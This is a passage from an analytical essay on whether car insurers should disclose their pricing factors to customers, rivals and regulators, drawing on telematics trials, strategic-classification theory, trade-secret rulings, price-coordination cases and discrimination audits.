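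Claims rose again once the monitoring ended and careful driving no longer earned a bigger discount, as the rule about savings and costs would predict. The programme also shows that drivers can respond strongly without knowing the weights, if they know which behaviours count and get feedback on them.

Drivers in a monitoring programme may respond to the feedback and money, or just to being watched. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by monitoring everybody. The researchers recorded the driving of 1,449 people through a phone app and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups got weekly feedback for 12 weeks and could earn up to $100 for driving safely. Compared with the group that got neither, these groups reduced speeding by 11% to 13%, hard braking by 16% to 21% and rapid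 acceleration by 16% to 25%. The improvements lasted for at least six weeks after the feedback and rewards stopped. That looks more hopeful than the rise in claims in Jin and Vasserman's study, but six weeks is short, and the trial didn't measure accidents.

The feedback didn't reduce handheld phone use, which the researchers blamed on the app's default settings, according to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026). The average participant got the equivalent of an "A" for phone use despite handling a phone for 6% of their driving time. Drivers knew that phone use counted, but their scores suggested they had nothing to fix. However, *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* reports a trial with 2,020 car insurance customers in which those who were shown how they compared with other drivers and could also earn money cut their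 handheld use by 15% to 21%. A list that only names a factor may therefore have little effect if customers can't tell whether they are doing well or badly on it.

Mileage seems harder to change than braking. Ebert and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which insurance customers braked hard less often but drove no fewer miles. A driver can learn to brake earlier in a few weeks, but her commute stays the same length. Telling customers how much mileage affects their premium may therefore not reduce driving much.

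These results make it hard to defend Washington State's disclosure exemption for recorded driving on the grounds that drivers would game the scoring. An insurer could reasonably worry that a driver who knew the exact threshold for hard braking would run an amber light to avoid crossing it. That is a reason to withhold the threshold, but not the fact that hard braking raised her premium.

### Publishing a rule that people will try to beat

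Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. A firm chooses a rule for sorting people, knowing that they will change their own data in response, even though doing so takes effort or money.

Suppose that an insurer multiplies a driver's premium by 1.25 if her credit score is 700 or more and by 1.50 if it is lower, and that this cutoff correctly separates lower-risk from higher-risk drivers. Reaching 700 saves a driver $148.50. She can raise her score for $3 a point, perhaps by paying a company to tidy up her credit report, but this doesn't make her a safer driver. If the insurer publishes the rule, everybody with a score from 651 to 699 will pay to reach 700, since even the 49 points needed from 651 cost only $147. The insurer will then give the discount to these drivers although they are still higher-risk.

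An insurer whose drivers pay to reach its cut-off score of 700 can correct for this by publishing a higher cut-off of 749. A driver who starts at 700 will pay $147 to reach it, but one who starts at 699 would have to pay $150 and won't. Only drivers who deserved the discount get it, so the published rule is as accurate as the original was before anyone tried to beat it. Drivers who start between 700 and 748 now have to spend money to keep a discount they had already earned.

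If the insurer kept the new cut-off secret, the rule would become less accurate. Drivers who still believed that the cut-off was 700 would see no reason to raise a score of 720, and the insurer would charge them as if they were high-risk. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error caused by secrecy the "price of opacity". They give a condition under which it is greater than zero, and recommend transparency in that case. Secrecy works in the simplest situation, where the insurer leaves the cut-off at 700 and nobody finds out, but it is risky when people learn part of the rule from friends or old prices. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who respond to a mixture of past rules, and finds that hiding the current rule raises the limit on how many mistakes the firm might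 make.

An accurate rule can still be bad for customers. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Wang and colleagues that disclosing an algorithm often benefits the firm but not necessarily its users. The drivers who paid up to $147 to keep their discount are an example.

The theory is more favourable to disclosure when changing a factor also changes the outcome. If an insurer offers a discount for driving practice that reduces accidents, it benefits when customers know the rule. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) analyses such cases and concludes that a decision-maker can gain from transparency. But people take the easiest way to get over a cut-off, as *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) points out, so where cheating is easier than real improvement, publishing the rule won't produce improvement by itself. An insurer that rewards low mileage but doesn't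 check the figures customers report should expect more customers to report low mileage than to drive less.

These models assume that people know their costs and calculate correctly, which few customers do. Björkegren and colleagues tested the theory on 1,557 people in Kenya with an app that recorded their phone use. They offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income or were intelligent. People sent more text messages because that was cheap, but found it harder to change how many calls they received. When participants could see the rule the app used, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. A model that accounted for how easily people could change each behaviour lost only about 8%.

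The Kenyan experiment is close to a worst case for an insurer, because the researchers paid people to imitate somebody they weren't, so cheating carried no risk, and because sending more texts doesn't raise anybody's income. An insurer that checks addresses and uses factors related to driving should lose less than 8%. It could also copy the experiment's method of giving less weight to factors that are easy to change, for example by relying more on an odometer reading than on a customer's own estimate of mileage. But a model built this way predicts less accurately when nobody is cheating.

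### Which factors are safe to disclose

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions hold together. The factor must be an imperfect stand-in for what the firm really wants to measure. People must be able to change it in a way that gets them a better result. The change must be worth its cost. And it must make them look better without making them any more deserving. Applied to car insurance, the conditions separate the factors roughly like this:

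| Factor | How a customer could change it | Can the insurer check? | Does the change lower her risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, past accidents | She can't | Yes | – |
| Speeding, hard braking | Drive more gently | Yes, if it records her driving | Yes |
| Alarm | Buy one | Yes, from a receipt | Yes, for theft |
| Mileage | Drive less, or understate it | Yes, from the odometer | Only if she drives less |
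| Address | Move, or give a false one | Mostly | Only if she moves to a safer area |
| Credit history | Pay debts, correct errors | Yes | Probably not |
| Job title | Choose different words | Partly | No |
| Browser, time of quote | Change it in seconds | It has nothing false to find | No |

The factors in the first three rows are safe to disclose in detail, including their weights. Mileage and address are safe if the insurer checks them, and an insurer that objects to disclosure because customers might lie should have to explain why it doesn't check. Credit history is a harder case because a driver can improve her score without becoming a safer driver. But she can't invent a better score, and raising it usually takes time and money. If she corrects an error, the insurer's data become more accurate. The case for secrecy is strongest for job titles and browsers, but the same reasons equally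 support using broader job categories and leaving browsers out.

Gaming is an even weaker objection when the factor measures demand. If the driver learned that her insurer had added $71.28 because she seldom shops around, she could get other quotes and ask for a lower price. This would change the insurer's data about her without shifting any accident costs to other drivers. The insurer might choose to recover the money by raising its margins on other people. Cofone and Strandburg don't count avoiding an unjustified decision as gaming, and most US regulators already consider charges like this one improper.

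Lawmakers would also have to specify what insurers disclose. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies firms that must reveal part of a rule but can choose which part, and how they might exploit customers' uncertainty about the rest. An insurer with that choice could name age and past accidents, which nobody can change, and leave out the demand adjustment.

An insurer could also tell each customer which changes would reduce her premium. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, tested this kind of advice on flood insurance claims from Florida and on artificial telematics data. In one flood case, moving belongings upstairs lowered the model's prediction of the household's loss ratio, a measure of how big the claim would be, from 0.46 to 0.31. But the model was so uncertain that the upper end of its new range was 0.56, above the original prediction.

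Four ways of generating advice were tested on the telematics policies, and only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations met the study's standard of reliability. The standard is demanding because it concerns a customer's actual claims, which depend a good deal on luck, so advice that fails it may still be useful. But a change that lowers a predicted price may not prevent any accidents. An insurer sets the premium, so it can safely promise a driver a discount for following its advice, but it would need separate evidence to tell her that she would have fewer crashes.

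## How rivals use disclosed factors

Rival insurers can also read a public disclosure, and they usually have more use for it than customers do. An established insurer might copy a factor it had never thought of, or use a competitor's weights to keep its own prices close to the competitor's. A new insurer might use those weights to set its first prices. Copying and price matching could leave customers worse off, whereas new insurers usually give them more choice.

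### Copying a new factor

Suppose again that half of all drivers cost $400 a year in claims, the other half cost $800, and all pay $600. One insurer spends $2 million on research and finds a factor that tells them apart. It offers the cheaper drivers cover for $450, signs up 20,000 of them and makes $1 million a year. Its rivals are left with a larger share of expensive drivers and start to lose money, so they have a strong reason to copy the factor. Once they do, competition pushes the price for the cheaper drivers down to about $400 and the profit disappears.

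The insurer needs a two-year lead to recover its $2 million. If rivals could read about the factor in a public document and copy it within a year, the insurer would lose $1 million. If it expected that loss, it wouldn't do the research. But if it would have done the research anyway, faster copying helps the drivers who are cheaper to insure, because they get the $400 price sooner. The case for secrecy therefore depends on whether disclosure makes insurers do less research.

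Rivals don't all need the same information. An established insurer may need only the name of a new factor, because it can test the factor on its own past claims. The weights are less useful to it, because they reflect another firm's customers. A list of variables without weights can therefore reveal much of a firm's discovery, unless the factor depends on data that rivals don't hold.

US insurers have made public filings for decades. Jin and Vasserman, who studied driver monitoring, report that every state except Wyoming requires car insurers to publish filings that detail their pricing rules. Quadrant Information Services sells software that calculates quotes from these filings. Jin and Vasserman used it to find what an insurer's five biggest competitors in each state would have charged its customers. In three Midwestern states alone, this produced more than 50 million quotes.

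Firms can also study filings in bulk. *Regulator Objections Quantified* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that ZestyAI, a company that supplies insurers, analysed 20,183 approved filings from a single year to see how often regulators objected. A rival could search the same filings for new factors. Regulators objected to about 44% of them, which added a median of 38 days to approval. A rival that copies a factor may face the same delay, but 38 days is a small part of the two-year lead in the example.

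### What insurers can keep secret

Insurers try to protect their models by claiming that parts of a filing are trade secrets, and states treat these claims very differently. In *State Farm v. Garamendi* (2004), State Farm failed to protect its policy counts and premium totals for each ZIP code. These data were not a pricing formula, but the Supreme Court of California held that the state's public inspection rule has no exception for trade secrets.

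The state's insurance department later applied that reasoning to the rules insurers use to accept customers and sort them into price groups. In *Confidentiality of Underwriting Rules Filed with Rate Applications* (2018), it concluded that the public can inspect these rules even if the insurer has marked them "trade secret". It also treats an application that keeps them secret as incomplete, so the insurer can't start the 60-day period after which its new rates can take effect without a hearing. The law firm Akin Gump warned start-ups about the opinion in *California Public Disclosure Rule May Mean Trouble for Insurtech*, explaining that the department had provisionally kept such rules confidential before 2018.

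Texas protects more information, treating it as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it. In *OR2020-27996* (2020), the state's attorney general found that parts of Progressive's car insurance filings met this test, and told the insurance department to withhold them and release the rest. The ruling doesn't explain how Progressive proved its case, so it is poor evidence of how much disclosure would have harmed the company.

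Florida's courts have protected the kind of data that California opened. In 2016 a trial court ruled that State Farm's quarterly reports on its home insurance policies were trade secrets, according to LexBlog, and an appeals court agreed in 2017. The regulator had used such reports to publish lists of the largest insurers, as Saunders reported for the News Service of Florida. In November 2026 another Florida appeals court blocked the release of 878 sealed pages of claims records from the insurer Heritage until the lower court decides whether they contain trade secrets (Santiago (2026), in *Next-day discovery bid backfires as Florida court seals insurer files*).

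Louisiana is still debating how much of insurers' rate filings should be public. A 2025 law opened the filings except for confidential, proprietary or trade secret material. Insurers can claim the exception by swearing an affidavit, which the state then reviews (ResourcePro's *Property & Casualty Insurers*). The state's insurance commissioner objected in a letter that the law would still let a commissioner publish proprietary information for political reasons (Louisiana Department of Insurance, 2025). The Louisiana Legislature's *HB 736* (2026), as introduced, would deny trade secret status to any information in a rate filing.

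### Whether insurers stopped innovating

US car insurers have kept innovating despite open filings. Since the early 1990s, they have adopted credit-based scores, generalised linear models and telematics. By 2017, insurers with more than 60% of the US market offered some form of driver monitoring.

This is weaker evidence against secrecy than it looks, because insurers could hide parts of two of these inventions, namely the formulas behind credit scores and the records of how people drive. Nobody knows how much more insurers would have invented if their filings had been confidential. California, where insurers can hide the least, isn't a clean test because it also bans credit scores and restricts telematics, which could themselves slow innovation.

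Rivals can copy an idea without seeing the data behind it, as they did with telematics. Reimers and Shiller (2019), in *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance*, compared insurers that introduced monitoring in different states at different times. A working paper from the same project, *Proprietary Data, Competition, and Consumer Effort*, reports that the first insurers' profits rose initially, but competitors with similar programmes then eroded them. The first insurers kept their driving records private but gained no lasting advantage, and the prospect of imitation did not stop them from starting.

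Giving rivals the driving records themselves could do more damage. In Jin and Vasserman's study, the insurer gave drivers a discount for agreeing to monitoring and earned the money back at renewal from the safe drivers it had identified. If rivals could see the records, they could offer those drivers a better price before the insurer had recovered its costs. When Jin and Vasserman simulated a law that made the records public, the insurer offered smaller incentives, fewer people signed up and customers were worse off overall.

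The loss would be modest. The whole programme was worth an estimated $13.30 per driver per year to customers and the insurer together, or 1.7% of the premium, so even closing it wouldn't cost more than that. The simulated law also differs from a duty to disclose factors. The insurer already told customers which kinds of driving it tracked, and a rival could learn that from an advertisement. The simulation is an argument against opening individual driving records to competitors, but it provides little evidence on whether insurers should tell a driver that her braking raised her premium.

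### Matching prices

Disclosure could also make it easier for insurers to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, by helping them notice each other's price cuts sooner. Suppose two insurers each cover 50 similar drivers, each driver costs $50 a month to insure, and both insurers charge $60. Each insurer makes a profit of $500 a month. If one cuts its price to $59, it wins all 100 drivers and makes $900 a month until the other notices and cuts its own price to cost, which leaves both with no profit. Over a year, the price cut earns more than the $6,000 from staying at $60 only if it goes unnoticed for at least seven months.

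A firm isn't tempted to cut a price if a rival can see the cut within a month. Personalised prices normally protect competition because a rival can't easily see a low price offered to one customer. Publishing the weight a firm gives each factor would remove that protection. However, most of the evidence on this danger concerns published prices or information about demand, not lists of factors.

The best-known case is the Danish concrete market, where producers had public list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging 25% to 31%. In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices individual plants actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions, hoping that builders would shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, found that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while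 inflation was 1% to 2%. Around Aarhus, firms' prices also moved closer together.

Albaek and colleagues checked other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement got cheaper. The regional pattern also fits price matching. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly every plant, and much less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after noting that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

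The Danish concrete study has no comparison market where prices weren't published, and plants in Aarhus make up about 70% of its national price index. Concrete is also unusually easy to coordinate on, since a given grade is the same everywhere and most customers have fewer than five plants to choose from. There are more car insurers, and they sell to millions of people at different prices. But concrete prices rose even though the figures came out about three months late.

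A closer case is Britain, where car insurers could see one another's pricing rules. They sent their rules to software companies so that brokers could give customers quotes. One of these companies passed the rules to Experian, a data company, which sold insurers access to them in a product called WhatIf? Private Motor. The Office of Fair Trading's *Decision to accept binding commitments to modify a data exchange tool* (2011) describes how insurers could see a rival's prices two to three weeks before they took effect and change their own in response.

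An insurer could also use the product to work out a rival's relativities by entering a very large number of invented drivers and changing one fact at a time. If a driver's price went from £500 to £600 when only her postcode changed, the new area's relativity was 1.20 times that of the old one. An insurer could reconstruct even a formula too complex to print as a table this way, without seeing any code.

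The Office of Fair Trading was concerned that insurers could use the product to signal price rises, catch anyone who undercut them and single out new entrants. It closed the case without deciding whether anyone had broken the law, and didn't measure the effect on premiums. The insurers agreed to use data less than six months old only if it was anonymous and averaged over at least five insurers. In tests on a sample of quotes, insurers that saw only the cheapest quote would notice a 10% price cut more than half the time. With an average of five, even a 20% cut by one insurer would be indistinguishable from normal variation for over 95% of the drivers tested.

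US filings are more open than the British product because they are public, identify the insurer and contain the relativities themselves. In California, rivals can read proposed rates before they take effect, though they would need approval to change their own rates in response. Yet US prices haven't converged as they did in Aarhus. Jin and Vasserman calculated that five large competitors in one state would have charged the same group of drivers average premiums of $263, $319, $422, $483 and $511 for six months of basic liability cover. Insurers might still be raising prices in parallel, but differences this large make close coordination unlikely.

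### When algorithms set the prices

Pricing software may change this because it can react to rivals faster than people can. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in areas with two competitors, where profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The increase came from the software, not from a rule requiring stations to publish prices.

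Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, simulated two sellers of the same product whose pricing algorithms learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. Demand was randomly strong or weak in each period, and a third party told the algorithms which it was, told them only part of the truth, or told them nothing.

Economic theory predicts that patient firms gain from full disclosure and impatient ones lose. In this market, two cooperating sellers would make a joint profit of 25 when demand is strong and 9 when it is weak, or 8.5 each on average. If one undercuts the other when demand is strong, it gains 12.5 immediately and loses 8.5 in every later period. If neither can see demand, their best option is a constant price, which earns each 8 on average, and undercutting gains only 8. Seeing demand raises the profit they can make by cooperating,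 but also makes undercutting more tempting.

The algorithms did the opposite. Those that cared little about future profits earned more with full disclosure, and patient ones earned more with none. Partial disclosure, which could disguise weak demand as strong, could earn them more than full disclosure at every level of patience. Wang and Ye conclude that restricting shared information could backfire by helping patient algorithms keep prices high. This is a reason not to assume that secrecy protects competition, but it applies only loosely to rating factors. The algorithms could see each other's last prices in every version, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when firms hide their prices or pricing rules.

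Publishing a pricing algorithm's code or settings could help rivals keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that algorithms keep prices high only if their designers choose the settings jointly, and that designers who each pursue their own profit end up competing. If that is right, designers could coordinate more easily if they could read each other's settings, while a list of variables would help them little.

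### New insurers and comparison services

A new insurer has no past claims from which to estimate relativities, the ratios that set how much more one group pays than another. Suppose it covers 200 drivers in the city and 200 in the country, and city drivers are 25% more likely to claim. It might expect 12.5 claims from the city drivers and 10 from the country drivers in its first year, but chance could easily change either number by three. If it charges everybody the same, it will attract mainly the drivers its competitors charge more. It could use its competitors' published relativities as a reasonable starting point.

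The British insurers first offered to restrict data for 36 months, partly because some said their prices for many factors stayed the same for that long. The Office of Fair Trading cut the period to six months after small firms and potential entrants argued that they needed newer data. This was a compromise, since relativities that hardly change are still useful to established rivals after six months.

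Insurers could also help newcomers by sharing claims data without sharing prices. At the time of the British case, a European Union regulation let them exchange figures on how many customers of each type had claimed and how much the claims cost, but not on their prices. A new insurer could estimate risk from these figures without learning its competitors' profit margins, which firms would need to coordinate on.

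Disclosure is less attractive to a start-up whose main asset is a new pricing method. In California, it would have to publish the method before it had many customers, and larger insurers could test it on their own claims data. Disclosure therefore favours newcomers that want to use existing methods over those that have developed a better one.

Public weights let comparison services calculate prices without insurers' cooperation, as Quadrant does. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver gives up $284 a year in savings by not switching to a cheaper competitor. But British comparison sites collect quotes directly from insurers, so public weights matter most where insurers refuse to provide them.

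### Which disclosures help rivals most

| Disclosed to the public | Copying a new factor | Matching prices | Help for a new insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label or types of data | Little | Little | Little |
| List of variables | Often enough, for a firm with its own claims data | Little | Some |
| Weights or code | Nearly everything, unless the factor needs new data | Makes price cuts visible | Most |
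| Reasons notice to one customer | At most the factor's name | Little | Little |

Rivals learn most from a pricing model's weights and code, can learn nearly as much from unlimited access to quotes, and learn least from a reasons notice. If a driver's notice shows that her area added 10% to her premium, a rival that obtains it learns that her area's relativity rose by a tenth, but not that it rose from 1.20 to 1.32. The rival would need notices from thousands of customers in different areas to rebuild the whole table. Washington State's exemptions for telematics and credit scoring models are therefore hard to justify as protection against copying if the notice only names the factor.

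Giving the weights to a regulator alone would prevent most copying and price matching, but new insurers and comparison services would lose the help that disclosure gives them. The regulator would also need a law that lets it keep the information secret, and California's law does not. In the State Farm case, California's commissioner gave the insurer's data to a consumer advocate, then said the release had been a mistake and asked for the data back, but the advocate refused.

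A regulator may be able to check pricing algorithms for collusion without seeing their code. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) studies a regulator that can query a frozen copy of each firm's algorithm to find the price it would set in any situation. The regulator can then map how the algorithms would respond to each other and look for patterns that keep prices high. So far the method covers only simple markets, such as two firms with three possible prices each, whereas an insurer may set prices across thousands of postcodes.

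Insurers can also learn each other's weights through a shared supplier, even when the weights are kept from the public. British insurers had never published their pricing rules, yet about 55 of them subscribed to Experian's product in 2007 and 2008. A law that sends the weights only to a regulator would need a separate rule against sharing them through software companies.

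## Finding errors and discrimination in the factors

Customers, journalists and regulators can search disclosed factors for mistakes, just as rivals can search them for ideas to copy. The easiest mistakes to find are wrong facts about one person, such as another driver's accident on a customer's record. It is much harder to tell whether an accurate calculation treats one ethnic group worse than another, and even a complete list of the variables may not help.

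### Errors in the records

The best evidence on errors in the outside files that insurers use concerns credit reports. For a study published in 2012, the FTC had 1,001 people review their reports from the three national credit agencies with an adviser's help. Of these, 26% found at least one possible mistake that could affect their credit score. After disputes, 21% of all participants got a correction and 13% got a different score. For about 5%, the score rose enough that a lender might have offered better terms. The FTC measured lending scores, but insurance scores draw on the same reports. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the claims databases.

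Few people look for errors without prompting. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises the credit agencies, reported in 2012 that fewer than one in five people got a copy of their credit report each year. In 2011 the agencies held files on more than 200 million people and received about 8 million disputes, so at most 4% of those people disputed anything. By comparison, 26% found something to question when an adviser helped them look. Nearly 40% of the 2011 disputes were about debts in collection, like the unpaid bill that may be on the driver's report.

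Customers often have good reason not to check their data for errors. If 5% of them have an error that costs $148.50 a year, as the driver's credit relativity did, checking saves the average customer $7.43 a year. Someone who has paid every bill on time has more reason to check if she learns that a missed payment raised her premium, but the notice has to be specific. She can compare "a medical bill in collection since March" with her own memory, but not "credit history". The state laws that make insurers describe up to four reasons for a credit decision are therefore more useful for catching errors than the factor names that Washington will require from 2027.

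The same is true of facts outside the credit report. Suppose an insurer has recorded 15,000 miles a year for a driver who covers 5,000. If a notice listed only "mileage" as a factor, she might not suspect an error, but she would notice the wrong number.

Finding an error doesn't guarantee a refund, because the credit agency must first agree with the customer. Under the model law that many states have adopted, an insurer must then recalculate the premium within 30 days of learning that the dispute has succeeded, and refund up to 12 months of overpayment. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 study participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded. About 70% still believed that their reports were wrong, and half of those planned to stop disputing them.

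### Whether a seller owes its customers reasons

Vredenburgh (2021) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their case to those who make decisions about them and to adjust their behaviour to the rules. Nobody can do either if the rules are opaque. She concludes that people have a right to an explanation, because it is necessary to protect this interest and the burden of providing it is tolerable. The explanation should cover both what caused the decision and what justifies the rule. For the driver, the cause might be a new collection account that moved her into a worse credit band. The justification would be that people in that band make more claims.

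One objection is that sellers don't normally owe anyone reasons for a price. A baker needn't explain why a loaf costs $5, because a customer who finds it too expensive can buy bread elsewhere. Vredenburgh's own argument is about "hierarchical, non-voluntary institutions", which, unlike a bakery, people can't easily leave.

Car insurance falls in between, because the driver has to buy it but can choose the insurer. Switching can solve the problem if her insurer entered her mileage wrongly, but not if her credit report contains a mistake. The argument for a right to reasons is therefore strongest for data that insurers share, and weakest for an insurer's own profit margin, which competition can correct if customers shop around.

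Some philosophers extend the right to an explanation to ordinary businesses. Kim and Routledge base their case on trust in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. A customer who hands over her data can't foresee everything the firm will do with it, so they deny that her consent is complete once she has given it. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases no such right exists, because explanations are often superfluous, unobtainable or not the best way to protect people. It accepts, however, that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch a wrong decision about an individual. Credit report errors fit that exception well, because often only the customer knows whether she paid the bill.

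### How a clean list can hide a difference

Discrimination between groups is harder to spot, because each customer sees only her own price. Suppose an insurer covers 100 drivers from an ethnic minority and 100 from the majority. Eighty of the minority drivers live in the city and twenty in the suburbs, and the majority drivers are the other way round. The insurer never asks about ethnicity. It prices by postcode and charges each area the average cost of its claims, ignoring expenses and profit. What the two groups pay depends on why city drivers cost more:

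| | City driving causes more claims | Minority drivers have longer commutes, wherever they live |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per minority driver | $600 in the city, $400 in the suburbs | $600 |
| Claims per majority driver | $600 in the city, $400 in the suburbs | $400 |
| City premium | $600 | $560 |
| Suburban premium | $400 | $440 |
| Average paid by minority drivers | $560 | $536 |
| Average paid by majority drivers | $440 | $464 |

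In both cases, the only variable is postcode, and minority drivers pay more on average, by $120 or $72. But if commutes explain the claims, where people live has no effect on their risk. Postcode is then a proxy that predicts claims only because minority drivers, who have longer commutes, mostly live in the city. A majority driver in the city pays $160 more than she costs the insurer.

Disclosing the weights wouldn't show whether a postcode is standing in for ethnicity, because a price multiplier of 1.50 for city postcodes looks no more or less suspicious than one of 1.27. An analyst could test for this by adding ethnicity to the pricing model. The postcode would keep its full effect if city driving causes the claims, but lose it if the cause is commutes that differ by ethnicity. Insurers generally can't run this test because they don't collect data on ethnicity. They could, however, record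 mileage and check whether the postcode still helped to predict claims.

### The dispute over credit scores

The FTC ran this kind of test on credit-based insurance scores in a 2007 report to Congress, using car policies from the early 2000s. The scores predicted claims even after allowing for the other rating factors. Using them raised the average predicted cost of insuring Black drivers by 10.0% and Hispanic drivers by 4.2%, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic white drivers and 4.9% for Asian drivers. When the FTC added race, ethnicity and income to the model, the increases fell to 8.9% for Black drivers and 3.5% for Hispanic drivers.

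Only about a tenth of the effect on Black drivers therefore came from the score acting as a proxy. The rest arose because the score also predicts claims within each group, and Black drivers' scores were much lower, with about a quarter of Black drivers in the bottom tenth of all drivers. An earlier study by the Texas Department of Insurance similarly found that the tenth of customers with the worst scores generally cost 1.5 to 2 times as much in claims as the tenth with the best, and that Black customers' average scores were roughly 10% to 35% worse than white customers'.

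Insurers say these results justify using the scores, because without them people who make few claims would subsidise people who make many. The FTC calculated that predicted costs fell for 59% of drivers when insurers used scores. It also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well with smaller racial differences.

Critics have disputed the evidence. Pamela Jones Harbour, an FTC commissioner, dissented from the report partly because insurers had volunteered the policy data. The data are also now more than twenty years old. The more important objection is that low scores partly reflect low wealth and past discrimination in jobs and lending, so charging people more for them adds to an earlier disadvantage. This would be true even if the study were perfect. It is also unclear why credit scores predict claims. People with few savings may claim for small repairs that richer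 people pay for themselves, in which case the surcharge has little to do with how they drive.

More disclosure is unlikely to end this dispute, because the two sides mostly agree that the scores predict claims and differ by race. They disagree about whether predicting claims is a good enough reason to use a factor.

### What one detailed filing revealed

US rate filings rarely show outsiders what a formula does to actual customers. The Markup (2020), a technology news site working with Consumer Reports, found an exception in the insurer Allstate's 2013 request for Maryland to approve a new car insurance plan. The filing included 92,792 policies, with three prices for each: what the customer was paying, what she would pay based on Allstate's new risk model, and what Allstate proposed to charge. Allstate adjusted the risk price to get the proposed price, using a model of how likely customers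 were to stay if their premiums changed.

More than half of the customers were paying too much according to Allstate's own risk model, but nobody would have got a discount of more than half a percent. The median overcharged customer was due a reduction of about $150 every six months and would have got $1.92. Most of those paying too little would have faced increases of at most 5%, but 1,831 customers, all already paying at least $1,883.97 every six months, would have paid between 9.5% and 20% more. These 1,831 customers were disproportionately men, people aged 41 to 62, and residents of areas that were more than 75% non-white.

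For example, two 32-year-old men in the same county each needed an increase of nearly 22% to reach their risk price. But the price for the one paying $814.48 would have risen by 4.8%, and the price for the one paying $2,617.42 by 20.0%.

The steep increases are less damning than The Markup suggested when it called the result a "suckers list", because they moved the big spenders towards the price that their risk supported. The missing discounts are harder to defend, because they would have cost customers more than $10.5 million in the first six months and Allstate wouldn't have had to tell anyone about them.

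Allstate answered that its plans complied with the law and that the Maryland proposal was meant to limit disruption for customers. It called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because the plan had never come into use, but raised no specific objection to the statistics. It had argued to regulators in Georgia that its algorithm used only variables that states had already approved. A customer's adjustment depended on her ZIP code, her years with a previous insurer, and the age and sex of the oldest driver on the policy. None of these looks unusual in car insurance, so the effect was visible only in the prices.

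The Markup and Consumer Reports went through hundreds of Allstate filings and found enough detail in only one, from Maryland, because regulators there had asked for more than the company first supplied. Those regulators rejected the plan in May 2014, nearly six years before the journalists published. New Mexico, by contrast, approved an Allstate filing without reviewing it, as it normally did. Rich Piazza, Louisiana's chief insurance actuary, told The Markup that insurers don't lie, but "they just don't tell you unless you ask the right set of questions".

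In California, comparable material became public only through a lawsuit. The Markup (2022) reported that documents from the case alleged Allstate had overcharged loyal customers there by $1 billion, and that the parties had agreed to try mediation.

### Audits with invented drivers

Outsiders can also test a formula without any disclosure, by requesting quotes for invented customers. Alessandro Fabris and colleagues did this in 2021 on an Italian comparison site with 2,160 queries. Drivers born in Laos got quotes up to €1,000 higher than otherwise similar drivers born in Milan. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries, one for every combination of ten characteristics. For each pair of drivers who differed in only one respect, they compared the cheapest quote:

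| Pair of otherwise identical drivers | Median difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | €0 | +€4 |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | +€29 | +€92 |
| Born in China instead of Milan | +€103 | +€118 |
| Born in Morocco instead of Milan | +€125 | +€148 |
| Living in Naples instead of Milan | +€147 | +€367 |

The researchers also sent identical queries twice, and in 98% of those pairs the two prices were within €5 of each other. None of the pairs that compared Morocco with Milan were that close, so neither chance nor a price update during the test can plausibly explain the difference.

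The researchers entered drivers' birthplaces, so this was not a hidden proxy. EU law forbids surcharges for nationality. Birthplace overlaps with nationality but is a different fact, so an insurer could argue that it had followed the rule. The audit can't show whether drivers born abroad cost insurers more, because the researchers had no claims data. Rondina and colleagues point out that Milan had more road accidents than Naples and a higher death rate, but insurers also pay for thefts and non-fatal injuries.

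Some drivers got fewer offers as well as higher prices. One company made fewer offers to drivers born in Morocco. A rule that makes insurers explain their prices wouldn't help when an insurer makes no offer, because there is no price to explain.

British insurers don't ask about ethnicity, so auditors have to vary the address instead. In a 2022 investigation, the charity Citizens Advice found that among 18,000 people who came to it for help with debt in 2021, people of colour reported paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. The charity also commissioned 649 test quotes, using six invented customers in eight postcodes. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where most residents were people of colour. Everyone in those postcodes faced the same prices whatever their ethnicity, but Citizens Advice calculated that 26% of people of colour in England lived in affected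 areas, compared with 2% of white people. It reported that crime, deprivation, accidents and population density couldn't explain the gap.

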